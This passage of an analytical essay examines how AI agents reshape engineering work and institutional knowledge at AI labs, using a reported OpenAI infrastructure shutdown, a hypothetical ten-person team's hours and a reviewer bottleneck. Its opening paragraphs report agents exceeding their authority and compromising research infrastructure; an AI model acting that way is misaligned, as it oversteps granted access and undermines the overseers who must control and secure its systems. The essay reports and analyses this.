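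Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had exceeded their authority, so a lab must decide separately which people and agents should know a system and which may change it. The engineer with permission to restart a node might then have to rely on an agent's account of the fault.

### When OpenAI's training system changed overnight

On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. A container packages a program with everything it needs, so it can run separately from other programs on a shared machine. The company later restored the service with significant additional restrictions. Computation for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows to fit the more secure environment.

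OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, so the fall does not measure how long the rebuilding took. Between 20 July and 6 August, OpenAI used most of its chips for experiments on Astra-class models to test the new safety and security measures.

On 7 August, OpenAI required researchers to run Astra in higher-security environments because early evidence suggested that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the chips in the workloads that OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

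Chips could therefore move to other work within a week, but knowledge of how to use them was harder to adapt. On 19 July, an experienced engineer at OpenAI would have known how to start a training job, which permissions it needed and how to get round the usual problems. Much of that knowledge was probably out of date once the service returned. The same would have applied to any context file that described the old steps and to an agent's notes from earlier sessions. For a while, the people who knew most about starting a job may have been those who had designed the restrictions, even if they had only recently joined the company.

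A change to the container service makes some of a lab's instructions obsolete, but it does not affect other knowledge of the lab's systems, such as what a healthy loss curve looks like or which node has a history of overheating. A lab that keeps these kinds of knowledge in separate files can replace one without discarding the other. After such a change, the lab also needs someone to tell every team and agent which instructions no longer apply, because people tend to keep using a procedure until it fails.

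The shutdown also weakens the case for leaving all knowledge of a system to its longest-serving engineers. When the rules change overnight, they have to relearn their work along with everyone else, though they may relearn it faster because they know why the old system worked as it did. OpenAI's figures cover chips, not people, so they cannot be used to test this.

### A ten-person team before and after

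In a hypothetical lab, ten engineers work a total of 400 hours a week maintaining the cluster and the researchers' shared training code. Agents then take over three quarters of the engineers' routine troubleshooting and help everyone write code, which doubles the number of changes that need review.

| Team's hours per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine troubleshooting | 120 | 30 | −90 |
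| Teaching and answering questions | 30 | 15 | −15 |
| Building and changing code | 120 | 150 | +30 |
| Reviewing changes | 40 | 80 | +40 |
| Briefing agents and updating records | 10 | 40 | +30 |
| Planning and meetings | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| Serious incidents | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 400 | 0 |

The team has freed 105 hours a week, more than two full-time jobs, but 70 of those hours now go to reviewing changes, briefing agents and keeping records. Eight people could therefore not necessarily do the work, as a manager might conclude from the first two rows alone. The 15 hours taken from teaching are a saving only if newcomers learn as much from agents as they did from colleagues. Chan and colleagues note that a lab could use time saved by AI for oversight, but might use it to advance capabilities instead, which would create more work to oversee.

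The team's total also doesn't show the large differences between its members. Only one engineer fully understands the code that combines results across chips, and another is the expert on data loading. Each change takes an hour to review.

| Hours per week | Communication expert, before | Communication expert, after | Data expert, before | Data expert, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing changes | 12 | 24 | 5 | 10 |
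| Serious incidents | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Routine troubleshooting | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Teaching and answering questions | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| All other work | 8 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The data expert used to spend much of his week on routine faults, so he gains eight hours for his own projects. The communication expert spent less time on them, and her extra reviews take more time than she saves. She no longer teaches anyone and has half as much time for other work.

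Her time for review now limits the whole team's output. Incidents and the remaining troubleshooting take 12 hours of her week, so she could review at most 28 changes even if she did nothing else. The team already sends her 24. Agents that write code ten times as fast would not raise that limit, and a new engineer who produced five more changes a week would bring the total to 29, more than she could review.

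An agent could do a first review of each change. If that cut the reviewer's time per change from 60 minutes to 40, her 24 reviews would take 16 hours instead of 24. She could also start approving changes without reading them properly, which would do no harm at first. Silent approvals rose at the company that He and colleagues studied, which suggests that overloaded reviewers may do this.

Training a second reviewer would help for longer. Suppose it takes 60 hours of the current reviewer's time. At the four hours a week she has left, it would take 15 weeks. If the team held back four changes a week, she would have eight hours and could finish in less than eight weeks, but the team would have postponed 30 changes. Afterwards, the two reviewers could share the work at 12 hours each. A manager who looks only at how many changes are merged would see output fall for two months and might cancel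 the training.

The delay would be much longer if she left first. Bodkin and colleagues propose that after an expert leaves an important project, the people who continue it should have two months to show that they understand it. In this example, about 200 changes would arrive in that time, and the team would have to postpone them or merge them without a reviewer who understood the code.

According to Shaw, Ford had similar trouble when it tried to replace people with AI. It found that it had lost critical knowledge and is trying to hire back senior engineers who had built up that knowledge over years. Shaw describes the case in only two sentences and does not say how many people were involved or what they knew. Rehiring can recover unrecorded knowledge as long as the former employees are willing to return and the system has not changed too much. After a change like OpenAI's in July, some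 of what they remembered would be wrong.

Shaw also cites an argument that software development is largely an oral tradition, in which the most important knowledge is the reasons for past decisions. Societies can pass on such traditions because people stay for generations, but software engineers change jobs too often. Agents that record meetings may now preserve more of these reasons. A lab can check whether they do by taking an expert off reviews and on-call duty for a week, while she is still there to help, and recording every question her colleagues and their agents cannot answer.
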